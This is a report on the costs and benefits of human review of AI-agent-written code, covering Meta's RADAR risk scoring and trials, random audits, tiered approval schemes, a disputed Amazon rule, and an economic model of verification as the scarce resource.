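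The rates also cover all 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed, but it merged only 62% of them, and people may have reviewed many of the others. The best evidence about the missing reviews is in a footnote, which seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That suggests a low d for these changes, but the experts were judging in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

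Meta later let RADAR accept changes up to the 50th percentile of risk instead of the 25th, and reports no loss of safety. But it compared results over time without a statistical test, and other parts of the system may have changed too. Meta also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that other changes took several times as long. The reported 35% drop in the time changes spent waiting for review and going through it is clearer.

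Meta has better evidence on giving the riskiest changes more attention. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes with risk scores in the top 5%. The trial compared Meta's ordinary process with one in which the system assigned an additional expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge a risky change without expert approval. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

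With the new process, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. These increases are relative, so if 20 in 100 changes would otherwise have ended below the threshold, about 22 would under the new process. Total processing time rose by only 0.45%.

Because assignment was random, the new process probably caused these differences, but the trial did not measure whether it prevented incidents. The risk score is a prediction, and authors could rework a change to lower its score and avoid the extra reviewer. Some of the abandoned changes may also have been sound.

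Telling reviewers why a change might be risky may help them find its defects. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024), 48 participants reviewed code with or without information such as the author's experience and the number of past bugs in each file. Those who had the information judged risk better and found more defects, though they were not significantly faster. The experiment did not test AI-written code.

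### At what stage a person should check

A person can approve the requirements and design before an agent starts, read the finished code, try out the program, or audit a random sample of changes. So far, this report has used "human review" to mean reading the finished change, which excludes approving a plan and trying out a program, but these also take up the same reviewers' time.

Developers already combine several kinds of check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. The interviews don't compare how well each practice works.

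Approving the requirements **before the agent writes code** is the easiest way to catch a misunderstanding. If the developer had asked the finance department to work through one partly paid invoice, the late-fee rule would have been clear in minutes.

Early approval also avoids the problem of oversized changes. Suppose half of the 10% risk in the complex change comes from a wrong requirement or design, and a 20-minute discussion has a 40% chance of revealing it. The discussion avoids an expected loss of $400 and costs $30 for one person's time, however much code the agent later writes. But it can't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying out a good plan, and some design problems become obvious only when people can use a working version.

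**Reading the code.** A reader can notice poor structure, a security hole or a temporary value that an agent failed to replace, as in the Bun port. But *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the official fixes. Extra code takes longer to read and can make defects harder to find, so it raises c and probably lowers d. Limiting the size of agents' changes would make this check more useful.

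**Testing the program's behaviour.** Someone who can't read code can still tell whether a program does what they want. A finance employee could enter a few invoices and see which ones incur a fee. The examples have to come from someone other than the agent, because tests written along with the code can contain the same misunderstanding. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Trying out a program also reveals little about its structure, and ordinary inputs are unlikely to expose a security hole.

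### Why random audits are needed

A rule for choosing which changes people read also limits which mistakes they can find. If the rule classifies a dangerous type of change as safe, nobody reads those changes, and the team learns about defects in them only when something visibly fails. A risk score trained on past incidents may then keep rating such changes as safe.

Even a useful score can leave many defects in the changes that nobody reads. In Adams and colleagues' example, the score flags 10% of changes but misses 40% of those that cause incidents. When Yu and colleagues tested a leading defect predictor on two open-source projects, it flagged only 17% of the defective changes in one and 12% in the other.

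To find out what a rule misses, a team can have someone carefully read a random sample of the changes the rule would let through. The sample must be random because engineers who choose for themselves tend to pick changes that already look suspicious. RADAR's delayed reviews don't serve this purpose, since the changes that meet its strictest criteria are exempt.

Suppose a team audits 300 low-stakes changes at 10 minutes each, which costs $4,500, and finds no serious defects. The team can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious defects is below 1% if the auditors catch every one, but only that it is below 2% if they catch half. Reviewing the low-stakes change in the earlier example breaks even at a defect rate of 1.5%, so if the auditors miss half the defects, the audit cannot rule out that review is worthwhile.

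Skipping review is much harder to justify for payment changes. Reviewing them is worth the cost if at least 0.015% have defects. If auditors catch half the defects, showing that the rate is lower would take about 40,000 audits that find none. Audits can therefore help justify skipping review when mistakes are cheap, but they are of little use when a rare mistake would be very expensive.

A team can audit some areas more heavily than others if it adjusts for this when it totals the results. If it reads 10% of database changes and 1% of changes to on-screen text, each defect it finds in a database change represents about 10 defects, and each one it finds in a text change represents about 100.

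An audit after the merge can measure how many detectable defects remain, but not how much harm an earlier review would have prevented. To measure that, the team needs the experiment outlined earlier, which randomly selects the changes a person reads before the merge.

### Who has to approve what

Companies and researchers have proposed rules for when humans should review code, based on the stakes of a change, the author's experience, and the evidence that comes with the code. Most are recommendations, and the published accounts don't measure how many defects the rules prevent.

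In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes three levels of oversight for banks and other regulated businesses. The level depends on whether regulators require human oversight of the function, how directly it affects customers, whether the company can undo the change, and how sensitive the data are.

- For functions such as credit approval, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and later approves the deployment.
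- For most other changes that affect customers, the agent writes and tests the code, and a person approves the deployment.
- For low-impact internal tools, changes go live automatically and the company monitors them.

Complexity is not one of the criteria, so even a simple change to a credit threshold gets the strictest oversight. The late-fee change would probably get the middle level because it affects customers. Its approver would see passing tests and would catch the mistake only by questioning the rule.

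Kang intends doubtful cases to get the strictest oversight, but the published algorithm doesn't always do this. It applies the rule for customer-facing code before it checks for uncertainty, so a customer-facing task with a doubtful classification still gets the middle level. Kang also acknowledges that a task can get the wrong level if the system assigns high confidence to an incorrect description of it.

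A type of task can move to a lower level after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, if it also meets other conditions. Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence, because even if one deployment in 20 caused a problem, a run of 20 clean ones would still occur 36% of the time. Kang's estimate that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of agents' speed comes from a model, not from a company that has used the scheme.

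Strangers can send AI-written changes to open-source maintainers with almost no effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they decide which of these pull requests deserve attention. Respondents wanted a limited change, an explanation that fits the project, evidence beyond the standard automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. They did not reject changes simply because an AI had written them.

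In terms of the formula, these requirements shift some of the reviewer's work to the contributor and may raise the chance of finding a defect. The survey recorded stated preferences, so it can't confirm either effect. The paper also cites a count of AI policies among the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of the 118 projects with a policy, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

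**Amazon's disputed approval rule.** The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the company's junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the report, which cited an internal email from a senior vice president. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. It also says only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

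According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Whether the approval rule ever existed therefore remains disputed.

Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied. Amazon's cloud division did confirm a different measure after an incident the previous December. The Stack reports that the division introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" but did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers AI agents.

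*The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) advises particular caution when inexperienced developers use AI or when anyone uses it to change old, complicated systems. The paper bases this advice on interviews, press reports and economic modelling, and did not test a rule that requires senior approval.

In a second randomised trial, on more than 5,000 high-risk changes, Paraspatki and colleagues compared Meta's usual method of choosing the extra reviewer with one that gave more weight to recent, relevant experience. Reviewers chosen by the new method commented 9.9% more often and approved changes 7.8% more often. There was no clear difference in how many changes authors abandoned or how many ended below the high-risk threshold, so the trial doesn't show that the more engaged reviewers made the code safer.

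### When checking is the scarce resource

The $90 hourly cost in the earlier example is too low if a reviewer has more valuable changes waiting. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar idea to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of doing a task with AI, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The amount people can check then limits useful output.

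Suppose a change costs $500 for a person to write and $135 for a person to check. If an agent can write it for $5, the total falls from $635 to $140, and checking rises from 21% of the cost to 96%. Even if writing were free, the total would still be $135 if a person had to do the same check.

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones according to these two costs.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
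|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The file converter from earlier belongs in the safe industrial zone because it takes little effort to write and test. The oversized complex change is in the runaway risk zone because an agent can produce it easily, but a useful review takes more effort than it is worth.

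Companies may use unchecked work even when checking would benefit society, because they gain from the speed while others bear some of the losses. If a company bore only $2,000 of the $200,000 loss from a faulty payment change and its customers bore the rest, the review would leave the company $5 worse off on average, although it would save the company and its customers a combined $985. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for more of the harm.

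They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Junior workers gain expertise by doing routine tasks, so automating those tasks removes part of their training. Experts who write down what they know can help train their own replacements. The paper recommends that people define the goal, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. This amounts to a human check before the agent starts and another after it finishes.

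The argument is a theoretical model and does not measure the cost of code review. It assumes that people will remain slow at checking even with better tools, and that AI can't reliably take over. An obvious objection is that checking may become automated too. Compilers already reject many errors, RADAR uses an AI reviewer to approve changes, and AI reviewers have quickly become better at finding known bugs.

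Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI used to check another AI may have the same blind spots, which creates false confidence. Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 70% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of defects get past both. If they miss the same defects, 30% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A team that sees two approvals can't tell which case it is in unless it checks some of the approved changes another way.

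This reply is weaker for checks that don't rely on an AI's judgement. A compiler or a comparison with an old program doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and running it more often takes few resources. But such a check needs a correct standard to compare against, and the late-fee change didn't have one. An agent that recognised the ambiguity could have asked someone in finance, who would have needed about a minute to answer.
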